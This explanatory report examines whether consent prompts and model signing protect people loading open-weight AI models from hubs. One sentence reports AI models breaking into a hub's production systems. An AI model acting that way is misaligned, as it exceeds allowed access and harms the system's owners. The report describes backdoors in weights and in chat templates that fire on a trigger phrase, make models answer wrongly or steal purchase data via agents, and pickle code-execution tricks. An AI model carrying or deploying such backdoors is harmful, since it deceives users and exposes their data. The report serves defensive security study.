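# Do Consent Prompts Protect People Who Load Unverified AI Models?

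## What happens when a model is loaded, and where the consent gate sits

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer publishes for other people to download and run on their own machines. Most of this sharing happens on model hubs, websites that store models for anyone to download. The largest is Hugging Face, which had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with an account can upload a model, and some uploaders want to break into other people's computers.

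Software that loads models often requires a person to confirm, by answering a prompt or changing a setting, before it loads a component that nobody has checked. The point where it waits for confirmation is called a consent gate. How much a gate can prevent depends on where it sits, because a model has several parts and a gate in front of one does not cover the others.

### What a download contains

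A downloaded model is a folder of files, which hubs call a repository. Nearly all of its size comes from the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A small configuration file lists what software needs to know to arrange those numbers, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. A conversational model also comes with a chat template, which converts a conversation into the exact format used in the model's training. Formats differ even between models built from the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two such models that mark the user's turn differently, and either would perform much worse with the wrong markers.

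Some models also come with custom code that runs on users' machines when they load the model. The reason is usually innocent. For example, a researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions has to publish the Python code for it along with the weights, or every user would have to write that code again. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including that of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model whose release in January 2025 led to many derivative models.

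GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on personal computers, puts the weights, configuration and chat template into a single file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). Volunteers make many of these files from the original developers' releases, so the person who uploaded a GGUF file often has no connection to the people who trained the model.

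These parts are all AI components, and so are extensions to AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools).

### One load, from download to first answer

Take a developer who wants to run a chat model with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. The developer writes a line of Python that names the model, and the library does the rest, roughly as Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes:

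1. The library downloads the files it needs, by default in their newest version. Nothing in them has run yet.
2. It reads the configuration and works out which architecture, or model skeleton, to build. A configuration is plain data, and reading it should run nothing.
3. It builds the skeleton. For a common architecture the library has its own code. For an unusual one it has to import Python files from the repository, and importing a Python file runs it. **A stranger's code can run here.** A consent gate guards the step: a setting called trust_remote_code, which stays off unless somebody turns it on.
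4. It fills the skeleton, which starts out with random numbers, with the trained weights. If the repository offers them as safetensors, a format that holds only data, the library takes that version and no code runs. Some repositories offer only pickle, an older Python format. **Opening a pickle file can run code.**
5. The developer types a message. The chat template converts it into tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads. The model extends the sequence token by token, and the library turns the new tokens back into words. **The template is itself a small program**, usually in a language called Jinja2, and it runs again on every message.

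The custom code in step 3 is the most exposed of these. It runs with the same privileges as any Python program the developer starts, so it can read the developer's files and use the network. It can also span several files. Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from repositories with custom code on five hubs and found that loading could reach 67,009 of them, a little over half.

Templates should be safer, because the software that runs them is supposed to limit them to handling text. The widely used program llama-cpp-python did not do this before version 0.2.72. JFrog, a software security firm, explains that a hostile template could therefore run Python code on the machine.

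### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Most file formats describe data, but a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out these instructions in order when it opens the file, using a stack, a pile of values that instructions can add to or take from. An instruction called GLOBAL imports a function by name and puts it on the stack. Further instructions add the function's arguments. REDUCE then takes the function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function with those arguments.

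Harmless models need these instructions because Python has to call functions to rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can use the same instructions to call a different function, such as os.system, which passes any command the attacker chooses to the operating system.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a toy file that holds one sentence for a friend. A few added instructions make Python run a line of code that prints a taunt. Anyone who opens the file sees the taunt and then gets the sentence as expected. A real attacker would leave out the taunt, and the victim would see only a model that loads and works.

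By 2021, the official Python documentation carried a warning, quoted in Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021): "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." Pickle nevertheless remains common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar popularity threshold but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%.

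The earlier figure covers repositories of every age and the later one only new arrivals, so the difference between them doesn't show a collapse within a year. Together they suggest that new models are moving to safer formats while old ones keep the formats they have. Not every pickle file gets opened, since many repositories in the earlier count also held a safetensors copy, which Transformers prefers. About 21% offered only pickle.

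### Hostile code and bad behaviour

One way a malicious download can do harm is by running code that attacks the computer. In February 2024, JFrog reported about 100 potentially malicious models on Hugging Face (Dark Reading, *Hugging Face AI Platform Riddled With 100 Malicious Code-Execution Models*, 2024). One used a pickle file to open a connection from the victim's machine to an outside server, through which an attacker could send commands.

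The other is a model that behaves badly even though its files are intact, meaning that the user has exactly the bytes the publisher uploaded. The model loads normally and no foreign program attacks the machine. The harm comes later, in the model's answers or actions.

A model's weights can carry malicious behavior. SoylentNews republished a post by a developer who slightly altered the first layer of an open coding model so that it responds as if its instructions included a request to plant a backdoor. The altered model, BadSeek, works like the original except that it adds a malicious tag when it writes web pages.

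A backdoor takes far less effort to put in a chat template than in a model's weights. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to existing templates and left the weights unchanged. The new lines check whether the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, such as "please answer precisely". If it does, the template adds a hidden instruction in the most authoritative position in the model's input, such as an order to give plausible but wrong answers. Across 18 models, each tested on 500 factual questions per condition, average accuracy was 90% with a clean template and 15% when the altered template met its phrase. The phrase alone, or the altered template without the phrase, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Ordinary testing would therefore have found nothing, and when the researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, its scanners did not flag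 them.

Agents make this worse. The researchers gave an altered model to a web-browsing agent and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. Only four trials reached the checkout form, and in all four the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. On AgentDojo, a much larger test of agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% and 69% of triggered runs for two models but only 19% for a third, so the attack often fails.

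Custom code triggers the consent gate in step 3, but BadSeek's weights are only numbers, which a safetensors file could hold. A user could therefore load such a model with trust_remote_code off and never see a consent prompt.

Attackers have already combined the two harms. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious ones. In the main campaign, the attacker appended a Windows trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine, to the end of GGUF files. Software that reads GGUF ignores anything after the weights, so the trojan did nothing on its own. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model's replies included a command that unpacks the trojan. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, adds that users had to paste this command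 into a terminal themselves. The other three repositories targeted coding agents, using templates with instructions to download and run a malicious script. Downloads stood at 2,428 on 27 November 2026. Düzgün counts these as victims in the title, although in the main campaign a download did no damage until somebody ran the command.

### What a gate asks about, and whom it asks

A consent gate needs a rule for when to prompt the user. It could prompt when a model includes custom code, or when a component is unverified. A digital signature is cryptographic evidence of who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. A component is unverified if it has no valid signature from an expected publisher and has passed no other accepted check. A model signed by a stranger is therefore still unverified, and an unsigned model is verified if a company's security staff have inspected and approved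 it.

A gate that fires on unverified components can cover weights and templates as well as code. It would also fire often, because people share GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they were built, as Fogel and colleagues note. Automatic scans can serve as an accepted check, but they miss some harmful models and flag some harmless ones. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. A signature shows where a file came from but doesn't show that it is safe, since BadSeek's maker could have signed BadSeek.

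Consent gates come in two forms. Some software stops during the load and asks the user about that particular model. Other software checks a setting that somebody chose in advance, such as trust_remote_code. Hugging Face advises users to turn that setting on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. I think the difference in timing matters, because a setting can go on approving whatever the program loads later.

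Three kinds of people may have to answer a consent request. A home user who runs models in a program such as Ollama or LM Studio probably knows little about file formats. A developer answers by writing a setting into a program, often on behalf of its later users. An administrator decides for an organisation's machines and may never see a particular model being loaded.

The developer's answer can affect many users. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the library beneath most of these models, has by default blocked pickle files from calling functions outside a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues describe how flair, a language-processing library, turns that protection off because its own models need other functions. One flair model had more than a million downloads. The researchers read its instructions and flair's source code and found it harmless, but its users had not chosen to turn the protection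 off.

### Measuring what a gate stops

Three things have to go right for a consent gate to stop a harmful load. The gate has to fire, the software has to obey it, and the person has to say no. Write coverage for the share of harmful loads on which the gate fires. Enforcement is the share of those in which the software really holds the component back and would respect a refusal. Refusal is the share of the remaining loads in which the person declines, or leaves a protective setting as it is. Then:

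share of harmful loads stopped = coverage × enforcement × refusal

A consent gate can fail through coverage, enforcement or refusal. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI release climbed Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Coverage failed because the repository's instructions told users to run a script directly, which bypassed the model-loading library and any gate in it. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports HiddenLayer's view that the attackers had almost certainly inflated the number. Enforcement fails when code runs although the setting forbids it, as happened through the Transformers flaw described in SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library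 allowed arbitrary code execution*. Refusal fails whenever somebody approves a hostile model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that coverage is 0.8, enforcement 0.95 and refusal 0.3. The gate then stops about 23% of harmful loads (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.228). Out of 1,000 such loads, the gate appears for 800 and is enforced for 760 of those, and people refuse 228. The other 772 go through because 200 have no gate, 40 have a gate that is not enforced, and people approve 532.

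Because no factor can exceed 1, the product can never exceed the smallest of them. With refusal at 0.3, perfect coverage and enforcement would raise the result only from 23% to 30%. Doubling refusal to 0.6 would raise it to about 46%. But with these values for coverage and enforcement, even a prompt that made users refuse every time would stop only 76%.

Each factor applies only to the loads that got past the one before, so the refusal rate has to come from people facing harmful models. The refusal rate for prompts in general may be too low, because people may be warier of a model that looks suspicious, or too high, because an attacker may copy a famous publisher's page.

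Coverage also depends on which harms one counts. Suppose half of all harmful loads worked through weights or templates, and the gate fired only on code. Coverage could then be at most 0.5. At 0.5, with the other two values unchanged, the gate would stop about 14% of harmful loads.

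## How models are signed and what a signature proves

A gate that stops at unverified components has to recognise verified ones, usually by their digital signatures. The main signing scheme for AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer developed it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. They released the first stable version of the software in April 2025 and published the specification in June.

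### From hashes to a signature

Model signing starts with a hash, a short string that software computes from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, the most common method.

Signing requires a pair of keys. The publisher keeps a private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that private key.

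*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out five steps for signing and checking a model. CoSAI is an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration, the chat template and any custom code as well as the weights.
2. It writes the hashes into a manifest, a list that pairs each file's name with its hash.
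3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result in a small separate file that travels with the model.
4. The user's software checks the signature on the manifest and the identity of the signer.
5. It computes the hash of each file again from the copy on the user's disk and compares it with the manifest. One mismatch fails the whole model.

Here is a toy model made of three text files, with the first eight characters of each file's real SHA-256 hash. After the publisher signed it, somebody added a full stop to the end of the chat template.

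| File | Contents when signed | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | abc | ba7816bf | ba7816bf |
| Configuration | hello | 2cf24dba | 2cf24dba |
| Chat template | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb3 | **ef537f25** |

The weights and configuration match, but the template doesn't, so the check fails. The attacker could try to hide the change by writing ef537f25 into the manifest. Then all three hashes would match, but step 4 would fail, because the publisher signed a manifest containing d7a8fbb3 and the attacker can't sign the altered one without the publisher's private key.

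A signature makes a list of hashes more useful. Many developers already record the hash of each package they install, but Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that such a record shows only that the bytes have not changed since the developer recorded them. If the first download was bad, later copies of the same bad file will still match the hash.

In *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the software company Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 2B and verified it. After Red Hat deleted the configuration file, verification failed with the error "Signature mismatch", although the weights were unchanged.

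Signing a single manifest suits models better than signing each file separately or signing the whole folder as one block. With separate signatures, a user could end up with genuine weights from one version and a genuine configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid. With one signature over the whole folder, any small edit would mean processing tens of gigabytes again. With a manifest, a user who needs only the safetensors copy of the weights can check that copy and ignore the pickle files beside it.

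A signature check covers only the files as they are when it runs. A program that verifies a model on Monday and loads it on Friday will miss any changes made in between, so CoSAI recommends verifying just before loading the model from disk into memory. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the project's leaders also want checks when a model arrives at a hub, when a company picks it for an application, and when a developer uses it to build another model.

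### Keys, certificates and a public log

A valid signature means little until the user knows whose key made it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways for publishers to establish this. A publisher can use a bare key, but users then have to get the public key from a source they trust. It can also attach a certificate, a document that ties a public key to a name. The publisher can issue the certificate itself or get one from a company's certificate authority or a public one.

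All of these normally involve a private key that the publisher has to guard for years. Whoever steals it can sign malware in the publisher's name until somebody notices. The OMS developers therefore recommend Sigstore, an open-source signing service that avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore's certificate authority confirms the login and issues a certificate that ties the account to a new public key. The certificate lasts only about ten minutes. The publisher's software signs the manifest and then deletes the private key, so nobody can steal it later.

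The signing certificate will have expired by the time anybody downloads the model, so Sigstore keeps a public log showing that the signature was made while the certificate was still valid. A company can also search the log for signatures made in its name without its approval, for instance by a rogue employee. The log can't prevent these signatures, and it exposes them only if somebody at the company checks it.

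These guarantees also depend on the software being correct. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw that had let an attacker with one stolen login token go on signing long after the ten minutes were over. Sigstore accepts keys of a type called Ed25519, in which the public key A is a point on a curve. A signature consists of a point R and a number s. To check it, software computes a number k from R, A and the message, and accepts the signature if

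sB = R + kA

where B is a fixed point that everyone uses. The message affects the result only through k. But the curve has a point that acts like zero in addition, and Sigstore accepted it as a public key. With that point as A, kA is zero whatever the message is, so the message drops out of the equation. An attacker can choose zero for s and the zero point for R, and this one signature then passes for every file in the world.

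The ten-minute limit didn't help, because a trusted timestamp proves only that a signature existed at a certain time. An attacker who timestamped the universal signature during the ten minutes could reuse the signature and its timestamp on files made months later. Chainguard, a software security company, reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. The OMS software is built on Sigstore's Python library, one of the libraries that needed fixing.

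### Which signer to expect

The fake OpenAI release that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 posed as Privacy Filter, a model that finds and redacts personal information in text. OpenAI had published the real one, openai/privacy-filter, only weeks earlier, and the impostor, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copied its description almost word for word. According to The Hacker News (2026), the impostor's script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it, which led to the download of a second script. That script obtained administrator rights through Windows' permission prompt, itself a consent gate, and told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore certain files. The last stage stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord data.

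These attackers could have created an account, logged in to Sigstore with it, and signed every file in the repository. The hashes in the manifest would have matched the files, and the signature would have been valid, because Open-OSS did publish those files. A gate that checked only for a valid signature would have allowed this model without a prompt.

The check works only if the loader knows which signer to expect, so the OMS command for verifying a Sigstore signature requires the user to supply the signer's identity and the login service that confirms it. IBM gives users of its Granite models a command that already includes the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com. If a user had run a similar command with OpenAI's identity on the fake Privacy Filter, the check would have failed.

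The expected identity has to come from outside the download. IBM publishes its verification command on its own website, and NVIDIA serves its public certificate from its own servers. If a user had copied the identity from the fake repository's description, the check would have succeeded because the attackers supplied that identity.

Many people who load a model search for a kind of model and pick a popular result, with no particular signer in mind. Showing them the signer's name could still help, since "signed by Open-OSS" might puzzle somebody who thought they were getting a model from OpenAI. It would help less with the six other repositories that used a similar loader. All six belonged to an account called anthfu, and five had names that presented them as GGUF versions of models. Volunteers publish many GGUF files, so a stranger's signature on one would look normal.

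How much a signature proves also depends on who can get one. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts Linux distributions with the registries where programmers share packages. Debian builds and signs its own packages from source code uploaded by a vetted group of people, so its signature reflects a judgement about the uploader. Registries for languages such as Python and JavaScript, like model hubs, accept uploads from anyone with an account. Some of these language registries sign every upload, so a release that an attacker uploads with a stolen token gets the same signature as a real one.

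### What a valid signature leaves open

According to Google (2025), signing is meant to let users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. If the developers, or someone who broke into their systems, put something harmful in the model before it was signed, the harmful version will still pass verification.

This has already happened with ordinary software. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, spies added a backdoor to a company's network-management software before the company signed it. Customers' computers trusted the backdoored files for months, partly because the certificate was valid (Pearcy, 2025, *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*).

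In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of a popular computer-vision package made by Ultralytics, using the project's own automated release process. These releases carried valid attestations, which are signed statements of where a file came from. The attackers later used a stolen token to upload more malicious versions, which had no attestations. According to Nesbitt, investigators used this difference to tell the two batches apart. A check that required attestations would have blocked the second batch but accepted the first.

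A signature can also miss a harmful change if it doesn't cover the whole model. OMS can include every file, but publishers often sign less. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack that works through templates and found that signing only the weights did not stop it, because people edit or add templates after the signing. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model is used would prevent the attack. This is rare on open hubs, where people expect to adjust templates and configuration files. Fogel and colleagues' backdoored templates would pass a weights-only check.

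Code that downloads more code causes a similar problem. The fake Privacy Filter's script fetched its commands from a text-sharing site, so the attackers could switch to different malware without editing the repository. If they had signed the repository, the signature would have stayed valid each time.

The largest gap may be in the files that home users run most. A developer such as IBM or Meta signs the original weights, but someone with a normal computer usually runs a volunteer's compressed copy. The volunteer has quantized the model, rounding each weight to about four bits to save memory. This changes the file's hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies.

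The volunteer could sign the new file. But Liu and Tsai (2026) argue in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer could just as validly sign a file with a backdoor in it. To be sure of the file, a user would have to repeat the rounding on the original weights and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that qualified, none published all the information needed to do that.

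Only a record of the computer setup was missing. Quantization software stores weights in small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Some computers multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. The last digits can therefore differ, which can change the chosen scale and so the bytes in the file. GGUF has no field for recording the computer setup.

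The gap looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. With only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the common four-bit versions. Once they supplied the rounding setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. A single compiler setting also made the results identical on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Recreating a file proves only that nobody tampered with the weights during rounding, so a backdoor in the original weights could still carry over.

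CoSAI's guidance describes three levels of maturity for signing, intended partly to record more of a model's history. At level 1, a signature ties a model's files to whoever signed them. At level 2, a chain of signatures links a model to the models and data it came from, so a quantized version could refer back to the signed original. At level 3, the publisher also signs structured statements about the model, such as how it was trained or how it scored on a test, and an organisation's software can use these to accept or reject models automatically.

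Higher levels give a gate more information to check, but that information still comes from the signer. CoSAI acknowledges that a statement takes the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", and that the user decides whether to believe A. If A turns out to have lied, users can stop trusting A, which protects them next time. CoSAI also notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

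### How many models carry a signature

Adoption is strongest where one company controls what goes into the catalogue. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models display a badge, and users can check the signatures with NVIDIA's public certificate. One NVIDIA illustration shows the badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Checking the signature would show that NVIDIA published that copy, but users would still have to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's release. IBM calls its Granite signatures experimental and warns that changes to the feature may break things.

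Nobody appears to have published a 2026 count of signed models on the public hubs. The latest detailed measurement, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), uses 2023 data from about 100,000 Hugging Face repositories with at least five commits, or recorded changes. Uploaders can sign each commit, but only about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits that year were signed. Only 296 of those signatures were valid, or about one valid signature for every 6,800 commits.

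OMS didn't exist in 2023, so this count doesn't measure its uptake. A commit signature is also weaker than an OMS signature because it covers only one change to a repository, and unsigned changes can come before or after it. There are still reasons to doubt that signing has become common since. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that a registry's policy influenced signing most, and Hugging Face had no signing policy at the time of their study. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires signatures, and 97.1% of files uploaded there in 2023 had one. On Docker Hub, which offered good signing tools but didn't require their use, the figure was 1.0%. Famous attacks, including SolarWinds, had no discernible effect on signing.

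A consent gate that fires on every model without a valid signature will fire almost every time, and most of those models are harmless. Düzgün's scan works out to one malicious repository in about 655,000. JFrog's February 2024 count works out to about one in 5,900, based on the roughly 590,000 models on the hub that spring. Both counts surely missed some malicious models, and neither measures how often people load them.

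So take a deliberately gloomy figure and say that one load in 1,000 is hostile. Let h be that share, and let s be the share of harmless loads that have a valid signature from an expected publisher. If hostile models never have one, then

share of prompts that concern a hostile model = h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − s))

| Harmless loads with a valid signature | Prompts per million loads | Prompts about a hostile model |
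|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 70.8%, Maven Central's rate in 2023 | about 293,000 | 1 in 293 |
| 99% | about 11,000 | 1 in 11 |

If no models are signed, someone who approves every prompt without reading it makes the right choice 999 times out of 1,000. Reading the prompt would not help them judge the model, because the same prompt appears for a research lab's well-known release and for a trojan.

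The Maven row is lower than the 97.1% above because only 72.9% of the signatures on Maven Central were valid. Nearly all the failures involved the publisher's public key, which, for example, had expired or couldn't be found. These look like honest mistakes, but a gate can't distinguish them from an attack. Automatic signing would prevent many of them. Docker Hub's software would not create a faulty signature, and Schorlemmer and colleagues found none there. With the Sigstore approach, publishers also don't have to look after keys. Even so, the table suggests that signing has to become nearly universal before an "unsigned model" prompt is a useful warning.

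### Badges and scans

Few models on public hubs have signatures, so people mostly go by other signs, many of which the hub supplies. Some of these signs concern identity. Git, the system that stores each repository's history, lets anyone type any name as the author of a change, or commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the hub marks a commit as verified if its author has signed it with a registered key. Hugging Face suggests relying on signed commits for pickle files, but there were only 296 valid ones in 2023. Outsiders couldn't check the verified mark themselves, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys and declined when Schorlemmer and colleagues asked for access.

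Other marks report the results of scans, which examine what a file contains rather than where it came from. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs an antivirus program on every file each time somebody changes a repository. A file gets an "ok" or "infected" badge, and a file with no badge may be waiting to be scanned or may have caused an error. For pickle files, the site also lists the functions that the file imports, so that a reader can spot any that don't belong in a model.

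Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that harmless files can contain code too, so JFrog's tool analyses the code it finds for signs of malicious use. JFrog (2025) announced a "JFrog Certified" checkmark for models on Hugging Face, and VirusTotal (2025), Google's malware-analysis service, later connected its own analysis to the site.

Scans can catch problems that signatures can't, such as a known trojan in a file that its real author signed. But scans missed the altered chat templates, and the fake Privacy Filter topped the trending list of a hub that scans every file. Scans and signatures are most useful together. In Pearcy's account, a scan shows what a model contained at the time of the scan, and a signature shows that the model about to run is the one that was scanned.

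A company can also check whether a model is what its description claims. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a tool that compares two models' designs and then, if necessary, patterns in their weights that survive further training. The tool could reveal that a supposedly original model is a modified copy of another. It seems a poor way to find backdoors, though, because a slightly altered model such as BadSeek would still resemble the original.

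A consent gate also can't easily rely on a badge on a web page, because people see the badge only if they visit the page, and the software that loads the model usually doesn't read it. Signing could solve this problem. Under CoSAI's scheme, a third party can attach a signed statement to a model, so a scanning company could sign a statement that files with certain hashes passed its scan. A loader could check this statement to determine whether to prompt the user.

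Badges also require trust in the hub. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. An intruder with enough access to a hub could in principle change both a file and its badge. If the publisher signed the model before uploading it, the altered file would fail the signature check, because the intruder wouldn't have the publisher's key.

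Automatic signing by a model hub protects users less than signing by the publisher before upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype from Google and its model hub Kaggle in which the hub signs each model during upload with the uploader's account identity, then displays a "signed" status. Publishers do nothing extra, which is probably necessary to get most models signed. But users could not detect a change that the hub, or someone inside its systems, made before signing.

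## The prompts and settings in model-loading software

The consent gates in the common loading libraries do not depend on whether a model is signed. Most apply when loading a file could run code, so a model signed by IBM is treated the same as a stranger's unsigned one if both need custom code. PyTorch Hub's gate depends on whether the user has approved the repository before.

| Setting and library | When the gate fires | What happens by default | What approval permits |
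|---|---|---|---|
| trust_remote_code (Transformers) | The model needs Python files from a repository | A yes/no question or an error | Those files run with the user's privileges |
| trust_repo (PyTorch Hub) | The repository is not on the user's trusted list | A yes/no question | The repository's code runs, now and on later loads |
| weights_only (PyTorch) | A pickle file calls a function outside a short approved list | An error | Depending on the user's choice, named functions or any function |
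| safe_mode (Keras) | The model file contains a stored Python function | An error | The stored function runs |
| trusted (Skops) | The file contains a type of object that Skops does not already accept | An error | Objects of the types that the user listed |

### The question in Transformers

When a program leaves trust_remote_code unset, Transformers first checks whether it has its own code for the model's architecture. If it does, it uses that code and ignores the Python files in the repository, without prompting the user. Otherwise it prints a message and waits for an answer. In the source code Hugging Face distributed in July 2026, the message names the repository, gives a web address where the user can inspect the files, and ends with "Do you wish to run the custom code? [y/N]". The capital N means pressing Enter counts as a no. If the user doesn't answer within 15 seconds, the load fails.

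Just above the question, users can read that passing trust_remote_code=True will avoid the prompt in future. Those who answer no or run out of time get an error that ends with a request to pass the same argument.

Many people never see the consent prompt. Its countdown depends on an alarm signal that Windows doesn't have, so Windows users get an error instead. A program running on a server with nobody at the keyboard also ends in an error. Hugging Face lists the setting's default as False, which is slightly misleading, because a program that explicitly passes False gets the error without the prompt. In all these cases, the only way to run the custom code is to change the setting.

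A user who declines the prompt usually can't run the model. In *Is there no way I can use trust_remote_code=False?*, Calvinnncy97 asked on a model's Hugging Face page how to run it with the setting off. The reply suggested opening a pull request, a proposed code change, to add the model to Transformers. Once the library has its own code for an architecture, the prompt no longer appears for models that use it, but writing that code is a lot of work for somebody who only wanted to try a model. Siddiq and colleagues describe developers who got around the setting by copying a repository and editing its files, or by patching the library. These workarounds create their own security problems.

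The message gives little help to someone who wants to decide carefully. It contains nothing about the publisher, what the code does or whether a scanner has examined it. If the custom code is in a different repository from the weights, the message gives the addresses of both, but only the first leads to the code that would run.

Transformers doesn't store the answer, so the prompt appears again the next time the program runs. It can also appear more than once in a single run, because a program typically loads the configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the weights with separate calls, and each call takes its own trust_remote_code. In *When I load model*, a user of LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, had set the option to True but still saw the prompt. The user had set it only in the options for the model, so the tokenizer was probably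 the cause.

If the user answers no, the software is supposed to neither save the custom code to the machine nor run it. In versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, a flaw saved one kind of Python file to disk before the user answered. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, found that the file still could not run unless the user answered yes.

### PyTorch Hub's trusted list

PyTorch Hub loads models from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each repository has a Python file, hubconf.py, with a function for every model it offers, and loading a model runs that file. A prompt triggered by custom code would therefore appear every time. PyTorch instead keeps a list of trusted repositories on the user's machine and prompts only for repositories that are not on it.

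PyTorch tells the user that the repository is not on the trusted list and asks, "Do you trust this repository and wish to add it to the trusted list", according to *Source code for torch.hub*. Answering no, or pressing Enter without typing an answer, stops the download. After a yes, PyTorch saves the names of the owner and the repository to a file and does not ask about that repository again. The entry has no version number, so it also covers anything the owner adds later.

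PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025) defines three values for trust_repo, the setting that controls the prompt and the list. The default, "check", works as described above. False makes the prompt appear even for repositories already on the list. True skips the prompt and adds the repository to the list. Running someone else's script that sets trust_repo=True therefore adds the repository to the user's list without their approval, and later programs on the same machine can load it without asking.

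PyTorch Hub never shows the prompt for repositories from four GitHub accounts, including pytorch and facebookresearch, or for any repository it has already downloaded to the machine. According to a comment in the source code, the second exemption is meant to minimise friction.

PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement*, the change that introduced the trust_repo setting, was meant to make users aware of the danger of running a stranger's code. To avoid breaking existing programs, the developers made PyTorch show a warning by default and then run the code. They planned to replace the warning with a consent prompt in version 2.0, released in March 2023, but the switch happened in version 2.11, in March 2026, according to PyTorch's release notes. Anyone who loaded a repository between those releases and still has that copy on disk will not get the new prompt for it. PyTorch treats the earlier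 download as consent, even though the user may only have ignored a warning.

### Gates that stop without asking

PyTorch's weights_only setting, on by default since version 2.6, restricts which functions a pickle file can call. If a file calls a function outside the approved list, which consists mostly of PyTorch's own functions, the load stops with an error. PyTorch's developers described the new default as a security improvement that would break some existing programs.

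A user who gets the error can either approve the particular functions that the file needs or set weights_only to False, which takes one word but lets the file call any function. Approving particular functions is much safer, but as Kellas and colleagues point out, it leaves users to work out for themselves which functions are harmless.

Users face this choice fairly often. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model the restricted loader would reject. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. The rejected files used 36 functions outside the approved list, many from well-known libraries such as NumPy, so most of the errors probably involved harmless models. A user who has seen several of these errors has good reason to expect the next rejected model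 to be harmless too.

Their own tool, PickleBall, tries to reduce the number of these decisions. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model and builds a list, specific to that library, of the functions its models legitimately need. It then allows only those functions. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. About 50 harmless models still failed to load, so users would sometimes want to turn it off.

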